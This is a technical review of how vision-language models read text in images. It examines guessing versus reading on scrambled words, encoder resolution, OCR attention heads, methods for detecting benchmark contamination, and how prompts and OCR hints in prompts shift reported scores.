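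In another example, the word "repeated" in the sentence "it won't all be repeated here" was shuffled to "eepetadr", and the system wrote "expected". Context alone gives little reason to prefer "expected" to "repeated", so the output looks like a compromise between the letters on the page and a real English word.

Liang and colleagues also tested other systems on the ordinary and random pages. The table shows some of their results, again as precision in percent.

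| System | Type | Ordinary text | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | OCR pipeline | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | OCR specialist | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| GOT-OCR | OCR specialist | 98.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general-purpose | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general-purpose | 98.1 | 46.9 |
| HunyuanOCR | OCR specialist | 97.8 | 38.0 |

PaddleOCR-v5, a pipeline that finds text and recognises it in separate steps, was the least accurate of the six systems on ordinary text and the most accurate on random strings. The other five scored within about a point of one another on ordinary text, but between 38% and 80% on random strings. Accuracy on ordinary text therefore predicts very little about how well a system reads unfamiliar strings.

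Liang and colleagues say that all the end-to-end systems, which generate text directly from the image, depend heavily on language. MonkeyOCR-3B is a partial exception, since its score falls by only 17 points. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL does 10 points better on random strings than the 7-billion-parameter version, though it should do worse if better knowledge of language simply made a model guess more.

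### Counting letters instead of words

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Three of the models, LightOnOCR, DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR-2, are specialised for OCR, and the two Qwen3-VL models are general-purpose. The study measured errors by the character, which gives credit for partial reading.

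Neither vision-language models nor conventional OCR systems were consistently more accurate on real scans. LightOnOCR and Kraken tied for the lowest median character error rate on Greek, at 4.1%, and Tesseract did worse than most of the vision-language models. But when a vision-language model got the letters of an Arabic word wrong, it produced another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. Greek showed the same pattern, with smaller differences.

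The group then rendered altered text as new images and counted any departure from that text as an error. One test changed the order of the words but not their spelling. Another moved letters within and between words but kept each word's length. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the median character error rate rose at the strongest level of each test.

| System | Greek, word order | Greek, letters | Arabic, letters |
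|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract | −0.01 | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR | 0.20 | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.17 | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44 | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| olmOCR-2 | 0.62 | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.35 | 42.45 | 26.24 |

Changing the word order made almost no difference, so these models relied little on the meaning of the sentence. They did rely on familiar spelling. In both languages, moving letters reduced the accuracy of every vision-language model more than that of either traditional system.

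Even so, most of the models read most of the letters. LightOnOCR's error rate on the unaltered Greek images was about 6%, so it still got roughly 81% of random Greek letters right. If its errors were independent, it would get only about 28% of six-letter words right (0.81⁶). The same performance can therefore look much worse when researchers count whole words instead of letters.

The two traditional systems also did worse on the altered text, although neither uses a large language model to write its output, so unfamiliar letter sequences seem harder to read in general. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty, rather than models "repairing" strange words into likely ones, may explain some of the larger rise in errors among vision-language models.

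### What the image adds to each token

To look for guessing more directly, the group measured how much the image contributed to each token of a model's own transcription:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt) − log p(t | prompt).

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens the model has already written. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without the page. For the scans, the group compared errors where the model wrote a different word in the same script with errors where it got only an accent or a similar detail wrong.

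In Greek, olmOCR-2's wrong words had a median gain of 0.17, compared with 1.40 for its errors of detail. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.17 means that the image made the wrong token only 1.2 times as likely, so many of these words were probably guesses. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, with a median gain of 1.97 for its wrong words, so the image typically made them about seven times as likely. The model was therefore misreading something on the page, not guessing from language alone. Comparisons within the same page confirmed the difference for both models.

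An error that looks like a guess can therefore have a visual cause. The model with the clearest signs of guessing is the OCR specialist. The pattern did not hold in Arabic, where all three models the group analysed had a lower median gain for wrong words than for errors of detail, though the gain for wrong words was still at least 1.48.

If the language prior only caused errors, weakening it should help everywhere. The group tried this with a method called M3ID, which changes the score of each possible next token to

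(1 + w)·score with image − w·score without image,

where a larger w favours tokens that the image supports. In Greek, this lowered the error rates of the two Qwen3-VL models by 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points. In Arabic, it raised them by 7.8 and 2.9 points. The prior evidently corrects some errors as well as causing others, and its net effect depends on the model and the script.

### When the letters are too small

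Low resolution is a rival explanation for poor scores on scrambled text, because small or blurred letters are hard to read whether or not they form a word. *MonkeyOCRv2* shows how the two causes interact. Its developers trained an encoder on 113 million images of documents and parts of documents. During this training, one decoder used the encoder's vectors to write out the text, while another used them to rebuild the original image:

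total loss = text loss + pixel loss.

The pixel loss is the mean squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. It encourages the encoder to preserve strokes that the text decoder might not need, since the text decoder can learn to fill in likely letters. For comparison, the developers also trained an encoder with the text loss alone.

They connected each encoder to the same small language model and tested both versions on coherent text and on text with shuffled characters. At a resolution of 1,288, both versions read 99.7% of the shuffled text correctly. The table shows their accuracy in percent at a resolution of 448.

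| Training of the encoder | Coherent text | Scrambled text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text loss only | 84.7 | 55.4 | 29.3 |
| Text loss and pixel loss | 87.4 | 72.1 | 15.3 |

Rebuilding the image nearly halved the gap, even though the language model was the same. The gap therefore depends on how much detail the encoder preserves, with the language model making up for some of what is missing. Image quality also affected the gap for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, another OCR specialist, which was 3.6 points at full resolution and 31.0 points at a resolution of 448.

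Liang and colleagues observed this change in DeepSeek-OCR when they put more and more of a story into a single image, which made the letters smaller. With 2,500 tokens of text, the system in Base mode transcribed the opening almost perfectly but changed the location of a bookstore from "Xingfu Road" to "Yingxiu Road". With 3,000 tokens, it wrote "Kingfisher Road" and invented an unrelated opening about the growth of the internet. The error began with a name that the model could not have guessed from the rest of the sentence.

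Small letters are less likely to explain the results in OCRBench, where each image showed a single word. If a seven-letter word fills the width of a 224-pixel image, each letter is 32 pixels wide, which is enough to read it, and spans more than two of the squares that CLIP's encoder divides the image into. The encoder may still discard some detail, since matching a picture with its caption rarely requires every letter.

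Better images do not always stop a model from guessing. MonkeyOCRv2 also reports results on CHAOS-Bench, which changes one character in two or three words on each page and measures the share of altered words a system reproduces. The small version of MonkeyOCRv2 reproduced 14.7%, or 12.1% when trained without the pixel loss, and a larger version reproduced 17.9%. Six other OCR specialists scored between 3.0% and 14.2%.

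This contrasts sharply with the small model's 99.7% on scrambled text. The two tests use different pages and measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an inability to recognise letters is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Scrambled text contains no familiar words to guess, whereas when a single letter is wrong in an ordinary sentence, the correct spelling is an obvious alternative that fits the image almost as well. A model that can read letters can therefore still write a different word from the one on the page.

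### Unusual tokens

Part of the difference between a fall of 57.0 points and one of 4.6 may also come from how the two kinds of system produce text. Language models write in tokens. A common word is often a single token, while its scrambled form usually takes several short ones. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it will write 90% of one-token words correctly but only 66% of four-token strings (0.9⁴), even if it sees both equally well. Many traditional recognisers write one character at a time, so scrambling a word does not change the number of steps.

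The MonkeyOCRv2 paper mentions this problem and adds that scrambled text differs from what most models have seen in training. However, MonkeyOCRv2 also writes in tokens, and it read scrambled text almost perfectly at full resolution. Its training data included images of random character combinations, added to cover rare symbols. Training can therefore largely remove the difficulty caused by unusual tokens.

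This also means that models may score low on scrambled words partly because they have had little practice writing such strings. Asking the models to copy the same strings from typed text would show how much of the difficulty is unrelated to vision.

### What people can read

People also use their knowledge of words when they read. They identify a briefly shown letter more accurately when it is part of a word than when it is part of a random string, which psychologists call the word superiority effect. But a person with a clear view of "egaesMs" could presumably copy it. None of the studies with scrambled text tested people on the same images, however.

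Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did test people in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, but they altered the shapes of words rather than the order of the letters. They split each of 100 eight-letter English words into halves, coloured one half red and the other green, and printed them on top of each other. They also cut up the characters of 100 Chinese idioms and joined pieces of different characters together. Ten human readers recognised everything. GPT-5 did best of the models on the English words, scoring about 20%, and no model got more than 5.2% of the idioms completely right.

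Models that could easily turn a vague impression into a likely word should have done well on these tests, because the answers were real words and idioms and one version of the English prompt gave the number of letters. Yet every model failed on "hardware", while "keyboard" was one of the easiest words, with a recognition rate of 55.6% across the tests. The human readers seem to have been better at using their knowledge of words to interpret damaged shapes. The models may not have separated the overlapping letters well enough for such knowledge to help.

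The comparison has some weaknesses. The more detailed English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused together", although they were superimposed. The two LLaVA models got none of the idioms right, but this is weak evidence about how they read damaged characters, since LLaVA-1.5 could not read ordinary Chinese signs either. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show what current systems can do.

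### Attention heads that carry text

Studies of attention heads can show whether information about letters travels from the image to the answer. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* looked for heads that carry this information. The researchers hid a passkey number or a sentence in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images, and asked the model to find what they had hidden. This task leaves little room for guessing, since nothing in the surrounding text makes one passkey more likely than another.

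For each head, they calculated

OCR score = answer tokens for which the head attends most to the answer's place in the image / all answer tokens.

They called a head an OCR head if it averaged above 0.1 over 1,200 trials and scored above 0.1 in at least a tenth of them. Then they disabled the 20 highest-scoring heads and measured the effect on other tasks. They did the same with 20 heads that copy phrases from typed text, and with random sets of 20. Natural Questions, unlike DocVQA, uses only typed text. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

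| Heads disabled | Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions | InternVL2-8B, DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 | 39.1 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 | 24.2 |
| 20 text-copying heads | 67.1 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 | 38.3 |

Disabling the OCR heads hurt answers about documents much more than disabling random heads did, and it hardly affected answers to questions about typed text. If the models had been answering mainly from general knowledge, losing these heads should not have mattered so much. But Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 59.7 with them disabled. Other heads may have supplied the remaining text, or the model may have guessed some of the answers, and this experiment can't show which.

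Huangfu and colleagues found that such heads do not determine the answer alone. In their experiment with pairs of images that differed in one character, swapping the content at that character's position shifted the output towards the other character, but never far enough to make it the more likely answer. Swapping content from unrelated parts of the image produced less than a thousandth of that shift, so the heads pass on information specific to the place the model is reading.

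Both studies examined models whose training included reading. Huangfu and colleagues scored heads only on text that the model had transcribed correctly, and kept only pairs of images in which it had recognised both characters. Their results therefore describe successful reading and do not show what happens when a model writes "already" for "ayreadl". The language model may be overriding misspelled letters that the heads still carry, or filling in letters that the encoder or the heads did not pass on.

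## Whether the test data had leaked into training

A model can also produce the right word because the test images, questions or answers were in its training data. This contamination can inflate a reading score even when the model uses the image. It is hard to rule out for LLaVA-style models because their parts come from several developers, who trained them on separate data.

### Four kinds of exposure

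Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, treat a test item as a question, an image and an answer. They call contamination unimodal if the question appears in the language model's text data, and cross-modal if the question and image appear together in the data used to connect or tune the combined model. Either way, the answer may or may not be included. These categories leave out the image encoder's training data, the source of LLaVA's letter information. For a claim about reading, it is more useful to ask whether the model could have learned the answer.

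| What the model saw in training | Example | Effect on a zero-shot claim |
|---|---|---|
| The test image with its answer | A shop front whose caption gives the name on the sign | Defeats it, because the model may remember the answer |
| The test image without its answer | The same shop front with the caption "a busy street" | The image is no longer new, but the model gets little help with the sign |
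| The question text alone | A web page listing questions about book covers | Defeats it if the answers are there too; harmless if the question is only "what is written in the image?" |
| Similar material | Other shop fronts whose captions repeat their signs | The model is still zero-shot on this dataset, but it had training in reading |

The evidence on parrot captions and concept frequency concerns training data that resembles the test data, which is not leakage in the usual sense. A score free of leakage may therefore still be no evidence of whether the model learned to read without being trained to.

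### COCO-Text and LLaVA's photographs

COCO-Text is one of the cropped-word datasets in the 2023 evaluation that included LLaVA. Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) made it by labelling the writing in 63,686 photographs from COCO, which also supplied the photographs for LLaVA's second training stage. *Text Detection and Recognition in the Wild* (2020), a review of the field, lists 43,686 of the images as training data and 20,000 as validation and test data.

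This split does not keep the test images out of LLaVA's training. It is separate from COCO's own division into training and validation images, so a photograph that COCO-Text reserves for testing can be a COCO training image. Both COCO-Text and LLaVA's tuning data draw on COCO's training photographs, so some images very likely appear in both. Comparing the image ID numbers in the two public releases would give the exact count.

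The transcriptions, however, were new annotations. Veit and colleagues collected them by paying workers to check the output of OCR programs and type out what the programs had missed or misread. Liu and colleagues did not give the transcriptions to GPT-4, and the COCO captions it worked from usually leave out the writing in the photographs. For example, one photograph that Veit and colleagues reproduce has the caption "a group of people point towards a green bus", while the words on the bus include "Transport". Another caption mentions barrels of vegetables but not the handwritten signs, which read "sweet potato" and "2.20".

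So LLaVA probably saw some of the test images in training, but few of the answers. Captions occasionally quote a sign, as the one about the hotel for dogs seems to. Otherwise, seeing the images could help only indirectly, by teaching the language model what the scene contains and therefore which words to expect. It could not have improved how the letters were encoded, because CLIP's encoder stayed frozen.

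Leakage is harder to rule out for CLIP. COCO's photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CLIP's training data includes part of YFCC100M, a large collection of Flickr images. CLIP may have been trained on some of the same photographs, along with titles or descriptions in which their owners could well have named the shop or bus company shown. IIIT5K carries a similar risk because its words come from pictures its makers found through Google's image search.

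LLaVA-1.5 needs a separate check because its tuning data includes VQAv2, a set of questions about COCO photographs, and some of those questions ask what a sign says. For those photographs, the model could have been trained on both the image and the answer.

### Searching for duplicate images

CLIP's developers could compare test images with all of CLIP's training images, which outsiders cannot do. For each of 35 datasets, they ran a duplicate detector, inspected the closest matches by hand and set a similarity threshold. This separated test images with a likely duplicate in the training data from clean ones. They then measured the accuracy of one large version of CLIP on each group. If r is the share of duplicates, the inflation is

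accuracy on all images − accuracy on clean images = r · (accuracy on duplicates − accuracy on clean images).

Nine of the 35 datasets had no detected duplicates. The median overlap across all 35 was 2.2%, and the mean was 3.2%. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

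The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Dividing the gain by the overlap shows that CLIP did about five points better on the duplicates than on the clean images. Country211, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The developers found that the training text for these duplicates often did not mention the location, so CLIP had seen the images without the answers. This explanation is less reassuring for tests of reading, because a parrot caption, which repeats the text in the image, does contain the answer.

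The same formula gives an upper limit on how much duplicates could have contributed to LLaVA's average of 53.3% on cropped words. If 12.1% of the test images were duplicates, as on Birdsnap, and LLaVA got all of them right, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 47%. With CLIP's median overlap, it would be about 52%. Duplicates could explain most of the score only if they were far more common in the OCR datasets than in the datasets CLIP's developers examined.

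Duplicates might be somewhat more common than a search would find. A detector that compares whole images could easily miss a cropped word whose source photograph was in the training data, and CLIP's developers could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images. Test images with duplicates in the training data may also differ in difficulty from those without. On Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on the duplicate group appeared to be 20% lower.

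A search can also report too many matches. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from research papers. Their detector flagged none of 2,000 paintings and 2,000 ordinary photographs. On SLAKE-En, a set of questions about medical scans, it flagged 19.8% of the images with one encoder and 4.2% with another. But when the researchers inspected all 20 flagged images, 19 of the matches showed different patients in the same kind of scan, and the last was uncertain. The models were also not consistently more likely to answer correctly on the flagged images.

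### Removing the image

If a model answers a question about a picture without receiving the picture, it may have seen the question before. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, turned this into two measures. They take a vision-language model's score with images, S(v), its score without them, S(wv), and the score of its original language model, S(t):

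multimodal gain = S(v) − S(wv),

multimodal leakage = max(0, S(wv) − S(t)).

The second measure compares two models, neither of which is given the image, so any advantage must come from the multimodal training. Chen and colleagues attribute that advantage to leaked test questions.

Many questions could be answered without an image, such as what shape "the round dirt circle" is or what the capital of Nebraska is. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at least six of eight language models correctly answered 57.2% of the same questions without seeing any images. Chen and colleagues therefore built MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions from six existing benchmarks. They began with 22,401 questions, kept the 11,607 that at most two of the eight language models could answer, and chose the final 1,500 by hand.

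Chen and colleagues' own results show a weakness in the leakage measure. A language model may score poorly without the image because it declines to answer or uses the wrong format, and multimodal training can change that without any test data leaking. They also tested the language models with two worked examples in the prompt, which reduces such failures. The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks, in percent.

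| Vision-language model | Language model alone | Language model alone, two examples | Combined model, no image | Combined model with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.7 | 33.0 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| Monkey-Chat | 25.3 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 60.4 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 29.5 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 60.1 |

Monkey-Chat and Sphinx-X-MoE each show 14.2 points of leakage by the published measure. Using the two-example scores as the baseline lowers this to 4.1 points for Monkey-Chat and 5.0 for Sphinx-X-MoE. LLaVA-1.5 hardly changes, going from 4.0 to 3.7. Most of the apparent leakage in the other two models may come from their answering in the right format more often.

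Song and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by telling language models to say "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. LLaMA2-7B still answered 25.6% of MMStar's questions correctly without images, which they interpret as a sign of contamination. However, random choice scores 24.6%, and the model declined fewer than a quarter of the questions in a sample of 1,000, so it was evidently still guessing.

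Contamination tests can also miss leaked data. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open models on test questions to see which detection methods worked. After one version of LLaVA-1.5 had trained on MMStar's questions three times, its score without images fell from 19.4% to 8.7%, so a test that looks for an increase in that score would have missed the contamination.

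Removing the image reveals very little about leakage in transcription tests. Every image comes with much the same question, so even a model that had memorised every image and transcription as a pair would have no cue to the answer. The method suits TextVQA or OCR-VQA better, because the question may identify the item. It would also be a sensible check on LLaVA's best-known example, the meme about the Earth from space. Memes circulate widely and people often retype their text, so Vicuna may already have memorised the sentence. Prompting Vicuna with the first few words would help to show whether it had.

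### Reordering options and rewording captions

A model that has memorised a test may depend on details that should not matter. Song and colleagues look for this dependence with a framework called MM-Detect. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffle the options so that the right answer moves. For captions, they translate the text into Chinese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. They then hide a key word in both versions and ask the model to fill it in while it looks at the image. The main measure is

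Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before,

and a clearly negative Δ suggests contamination. They also report the share of items that the model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

To validate the method, the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions in its tuning data. The clean model scored 61.4% before the answer options were shuffled and 61.5% after. Three contaminated versions, which were given the leaked questions early, midway or late in training, lost between 2.1 and 3.4 points after shuffling. With 1,000 leaked captions from the NoCaps dataset, the drops were 3.4 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the clean model.

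The drops are much smaller than the inflation they are meant to reveal. The leaked ScienceQA questions raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average, and 5.9 of those points remained after shuffling, so the models had learned the answers and not just their positions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss contamination in a model that generalises well enough to answer the altered questions.

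Sampling error is another problem. On COCO captions, the released LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 19.0% of 1,000 items when the wording changed and gained 18.4%, for a Δ of −0.6. The standard error of such a difference is about

√(190 + 184) / 1,000 ≈ 1.9 percentage points.

Song and colleagues classify a Δ between −1.1 and −2.4 as minor leakage in caption datasets, but differences of that size could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for their largest multiple-choice result, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.3 points on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions, more than four standard errors. But a bias toward certain option positions could also cause a drop without any leakage.

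LLaVA-1.5's −0.6 is also puzzling because the released model had trained on COCO's caption data, yet Song and colleagues got the same result when they retrained the model without that data. Their comparison model, trained with the data, got −3.2.

### Likelihood and order

Other detectors use the probabilities a model assigns to text, so they generally require access to the model's internal scores. The simplest rely on the idea that memorised text should be unusually predictable to the model. Song and colleagues measured this in LLaVA-1.5-13B with perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty. Perplexity was between 1.44 and 1.82 on all four datasets they tried. Instruction tuning makes a model assign high probability to many answers, so memorised ones are hard to distinguish from the rest.

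A subtler test uses the order of the items in the published file. If a model never trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other. Xu and colleagues compared it with 10,000 random orders and calculated

p = (1 + number of random orders at least as likely as the published one) / 10,001.

A small p-value suggests that the model learned the items in sequence. The test can miss a model that trained on the same items in shuffled order, and it failed on models that Park and colleagues had contaminated. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5-7B had p = 0.926 before it trained on the test questions and between 0.927 and 0.935 afterwards. On MMStar, Qwen2-VL had p = 0.006 before Park and colleagues contaminated it. That may be a false alarm, or Qwen2-VL may already have trained on the questions in the older benchmarks they came from.

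### When an unexposed model fails the test

Xu and colleagues published the strongest reason for caution in June 2026. Two of their four detectors used Min-K%++, a score for how probable an answer's least likely tokens are under a model, relative to the alternative tokens. One detector flagged a model if more than 5% of its scores were at least 100 units above the other models' median for the same question. The other listed the 25 questions with the highest scores for each model and checked whether the models' lists overlapped more than expected by chance.

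On SLAKE-En, both detectors seemed to find serious contamination. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general model, each exceeded the threshold on about 24% of questions. Their top-25 lists were identical, though they would be expected to share less than one question by chance.

Xu and colleagues then added BLIP-2, which has no known training on medical questions. It exceeded the threshold on 19.8% of questions, compared with 19.2% for CheXagent and 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision in the enlarged group. Its top-25 list was the same as theirs. Because BLIP-2 also showed the pattern, shared exposure to the medical questions could not explain it, and the researchers withdrew their earlier interpretation.

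Their explanation is that models use different scales. Write e for how easy a question is for any model, g for how strongly a particular model's score rises with easiness, and g̃ for the median of g among the comparison models. Leaving out noise and constant offsets, the difference from the median is

(g − g̃)·e + effect of memorisation.

A model with a large g will stand out on easy questions even if it memorised nothing. All the flagged questions were closed, with short answers such as yes, no or the name of an organ. In a simulation without any contamination, the detector still flagged 30.7% of the items for one model.

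The order test was more reliable, but it also needed a control. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, it flagged both LLaVA-OneVision (p = 0.002) and the control, BLIP-2 (p = 0.0016). The published file seems to group questions by source image, so a model can assign that order a higher probability without having trained on the file. On SLAKE-En, the test flagged Qwen2.5-VL (p = 0.0005) but not BLIP-2, which makes leakage a more plausible explanation there.

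One control may not be enough. InstructBLIP, a second general model that Xu and colleagues tested, did not show the PathVQA pattern (p = 1.0). If it had been their only control, they would probably have accused LLaVA-OneVision of training on the test. A good control should be a model that had no access to the test data but is otherwise similar to the suspect model, including in how confidently it gives short answers. For LLaVA, the closest control would be LLaVA itself, retrained without the suspect images. Its two training stages together took less than a day.

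### Changing the picture and the answer

Park and colleagues propose detecting leaked test data by altering what the image shows. They choose a new correct answer for a multiple-choice question, and GPT-4o writes a detailed caption that fits it. An image generator then produces a new picture from the caption and an outline of the original, so the composition stays similar. In one example, the number on a speed-limit sign changes, and the correct answer changes with it. A model that can read the sign should still answer correctly, while one that has memorized the original picture may give the old answer.

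The generator often fails, especially with text, so people removed pictures that did not clearly support the new answer. This left 440 of the 765 RealWorldQA questions and about a third of MMStar. The table compares detectors on one clean LLaVA-1.5-7B and six versions trained on MMStar for one to three passes. It gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, which for the test without images are relative to the clean model's score.

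| Change to the test | Clean model | Contaminated versions | Versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture and answer | +31.5 | −16.2 to −8.3 | 6 of 6 |
| Image removed | – | −10.7 to +11.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Options rotated, all rotations must be right | −11.7 | −28.7 to +1.2 | 4 of 6 |
| Wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | +34.1 | +1.0 to +21.0 | 0 of 6 |

Changing the picture was the only method that detected every contaminated version of the model. The results in the last row are partly due to Park and colleagues counting a detection only when accuracy fell. Irrelevant wrong options raised the clean model's accuracy much more than any contaminated model's, so a comparison with a clean control would have distinguished them.

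The new pictures were also much easier than the originals for a clean model, whose accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.3%. A mildly contaminated model could gain much less than that and still improve, so the method would not flag it. This is less of a problem on RealWorldQA, where the clean model gained only 4.3 points.

In most of these experiments, the models trained on little besides the test itself. Park and colleagues tested a more realistic case by mixing RealWorldQA into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 tuning samples and training for one pass. Accuracy was 51.8% on the original pictures and 50.0% on the new ones. They count this as a detection, but 1.8 points is a net difference of only eight pictures out of 440. The leak also didn't raise the score on the original pictures, where the clean model scored 52.1%. A few leaked questions in a large training set may therefore be hard to detect and do little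 to raise the model's score.

### When the training data is secret

Outsiders can search LLaVA's own training data for test images and transcriptions, but for CLIP and most commercial systems they have to rely on dates, the developers' statements and the model's behaviour. Song and colleagues compared benchmarks with the data sources that developers list in their technical reports. This can identify possible overlap but can't show which images a developer used.

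Dates can give a firmer answer. CLIP's developers knew that the Hateful Memes dataset could not overlap with their training data, because it contained images made after they had finished collecting. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes a benchmark that its makers keep updating for this reason. New images rule out exposure to the test itself, but not to similar material.

A flag from a detector is circumstantial evidence of leakage, and it is stronger if suitable controls pass the same test. A clean result is weaker evidence of absence, as a short calculation shows. Let π be the probability of contamination before the test, m the chance that the detector misses it, and f the chance of a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of contamination is

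m·π / [m·π + (1 − f)·(1 − π)].

This example assumes a 50% probability of contamination before testing (π = 0.5) and no false positives (f = 0). Rotating the options missed two of six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5, all trained on the entire test, so the miss rate m is about 1/3. At that rate, a clean result lowers the probability of contamination from 50% to 25%. If a detector misses nine out of ten cases of lighter contamination, a clean result lowers the probability only to 47%.

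For LLaVA-style models, newly made images give better evidence than any of these detectors. LLaVA-1.5, for example, scored high on the unscrambled dictionary words in OCRBench. Yuliang Liu and colleagues made those images years after OpenAI trained CLIP, so CLIP cannot have memorised them, though it may have learned to read from similar ones.

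## How prompts and scoring rules change the result

New images rule out memorised answers, but a model's score still depends on the software that runs it, the wording of the prompt and the rule for marking its output. In an early draft of their 2023 study, Yuliang Liu and colleagues tested a version of BLIP-2 with a 6.7-billion-parameter language model. It recognised 68.8% of cropped words but correctly answered only 2.6% of the questions about photographs in TextVQA. In a later version of the study, the same model scored 23.5% on TextVQA.

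### Two libraries with opposite results

In the draft, Yuliang Liu and colleagues observed that BLIP-2 gave empty answers to the questions, and suggested that its language model was too weak to find the relevant text. The notes published with their code suggest a different cause. When the group ran BLIP-2 with code from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, it recognised words well but left questions unanswered. With LAVIS, a library from BLIP-2's own developers, it answered questions normally but recognised words poorly. The group concluded that the software for running it still needed work, and reported the higher of the two scores.

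Taking the maximum makes sense if the aim is to find the model's best performance. But the resulting row of scores doesn't describe any single working system, and the notes mention this treatment only for BLIP-2. The first explanation also shows how easily a software fault can be mistaken for a fact about a model's abilities.

OpenFlamingo's results changed by a similar amount. Its score on artistic words rose from 30.7% in the early draft to 60.6% in the version with 24 datasets, while LLaVA's changed by about one point. New weights, a different prompt or corrected code could each have caused the increase. OpenFlamingo looked far worse at reading than LLaVA in the draft, but the two are almost level on this dataset in the later version.

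### The wording of the request

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP does better on text datasets when the candidate string is in quotation marks. A likely reason is that "a photo of coffee" fits a picture of a cup at least as well as a picture of the word, while captions that give the text on a sign often put it in quotation marks. Radford and colleagues also found that, across 36 datasets, choosing better phrases and averaging over several of them raised CLIP's accuracy by almost five points, about as much as using four times the computation.

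When a model writes its own answers, the prompt's wording also affects their length. LLaVA tends to give long answers, so *Visually-Situated Natural Language Understanding with Contrastive Reading Model* (2023) included an example of a brief answer in its prompt. LLaVA-1.5 needs no example because its developers trained it to follow the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." They added this sentence to training questions from four datasets, including OCR-VQA, and used it again when they tested the model on TextVQA. If a test gives credit only for short answers, LLaVA-1.5 will therefore beat the original LLaVA partly because it follows the format.

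*Promptception* (2025) measured the effect of prompt wording separately from other changes. It tested ten vision-language models with 61 types of prompt, and accuracy varied by up to 15% for some models and prompts. The tests were multiple-choice, so the effect on transcription could be larger or smaller.

Results also depend on how the question is presented. *VoQA* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts the question inside the image instead of supplying it as text. The questions come from existing datasets, including TextVQA, but both open and commercial models did substantially worse on them in this form. A model that fails may have misread the question, or it may have read it without treating it as a request.

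Many published comparisons use only one prompt. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, reports that with an evaluation library's default prompts, its 8-billion-parameter model beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 benchmarks. Default prompts make the results easier to repeat, but they don't show how many of the 18 wins would hold with different wording.

### When the prompt contains the text

Some TextVQA prompts include words that a separate OCR system has read from the photograph. LLaVA-1.5's public test script takes its prompts from a file with "ocr" in the name, and the scoring code looks for a line beginning "Reference OCR token:". The list of test prompts published with the model includes only the short-answer instruction for TextVQA, so a reader would assume the model worked from the image alone.

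*Cobra* (2024) shows how much the extra line of OCR text helps on TextVQA. It compares scores with and without the line for two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and the paper's own model, Cobra, which is built on Mamba, a recurrent type of language model. The scores are percentages.

| Model | OCR text before the question | OCR text after the question | No OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | – | 58.2 | 46.1 |
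| Cobra-3.5B | 58.2 | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Cobra-8B | 59.5 | 43.0 | 50.7 |

Including OCR text in the prompt raises LLaVA-1.5's score by 12.1 points. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves this text out and reports 47.8%, similar to the other score without it. The higher score measures how well LLaVA-1.5 and an OCR system work together, so it doesn't measure the model's own reading.

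Cobra-8B's score varies by 16.5 points depending only on the order of the same image, question and OCR text. In the order that LLaVA uses, Cobra-8B scores lower with the OCR text than without it. Cobra's developers attribute this sensitivity to the model's recurrent design, so order may matter less in LLaVA-style models.

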